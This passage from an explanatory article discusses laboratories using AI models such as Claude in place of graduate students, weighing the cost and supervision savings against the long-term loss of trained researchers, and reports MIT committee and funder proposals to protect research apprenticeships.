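Data & Society reports that some scientists use AI systems as "proxy graduate students" because the systems are cheaper than students and fast enough for many routine tasks. MIT's committee also heard from instructors who were considering using AI agents instead of undergraduates as research assistants.

Schwartz's December project gives a rough idea of what such a laboratory would save. The model cost a few hundred dollars at list price, while a doctoral student in the United States costs a grant tens of thousands of dollars a year. But Schwartz also spent 50 to 60 hours on the project, according to the blog post. An adviser who meets a student for an hour every week spends about 50 hours a year. So the model saved him a lot of money and many months of waiting, but perhaps not much supervision. Newer models need less supervision, as the nine-loop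 run showed, so a student probably compares even less well now.

Laboratory heads still have a selfish reason to take beginners. Advisers accept slow work from second-year students partly because those students can lead their own projects two years later. A laboratory that hires no second-years in 2026 will have no experienced students in 2028. That shortage matters only if people are still better than models at open-ended research by then. Advisers who believe Schwartz's forecast of PhD-level models by March 2027 would lose most of this reason to take beginners.

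Replacing a student with Claude is also worse for science than for the laboratory that does it, because that laboratory keeps all the savings while every laboratory shares the eventual shortage of people who can judge research. Each laboratory head can reasonably hope that somebody else will do the training.

MIT's committee therefore wants the university to protect training directly. It argues that research on campus is also an apprenticeship, so the apparent inefficiency of teaching beginners is "a feature, not a bug". Since 1969 MIT has run a programme that places undergraduates in research groups for pay or academic credit. It reaches 93 percent of undergraduates and 58 percent of the faculty. The committee would like to expand the programme, perhaps let such work count towards a degree, and consider more doctoral places linked to industry. It also proposes a fund to pay for teaching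 experiments and for students to work on them.

The undergraduate programme shows that a university can keep thousands of beginners in laboratories if it decides that the purpose is to educate them. But for most of the programme's history, professors had no AI agent to use instead of students, so we can't infer from its record whether they will keep offering places. The expansion and the fund are still proposals.

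Funders could also pay for students with money that a laboratory can't spend on computing. Fellowships such as those of the US National Science Foundation already go to a particular student, so her adviser saves nothing by replacing her with Claude. Offering more of them would be the simplest way to keep places open. A fellowship doesn't guarantee that the student learns anything, because her adviser can still give the interesting work to Claude. A funder could ask for a plan like the one for the C-parameter, stating what the student will derive herself and who will examine her on it.

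Funders could also judge laboratory heads partly by what their former students can do. This would reward good training most directly, but it is only an idea, and the measure would be slow and noisy. A professor might train ten students in a decade, most of whom leave research for reasons unrelated to her. An independent oral exam at the end of each student's first project would give funders results within a year.
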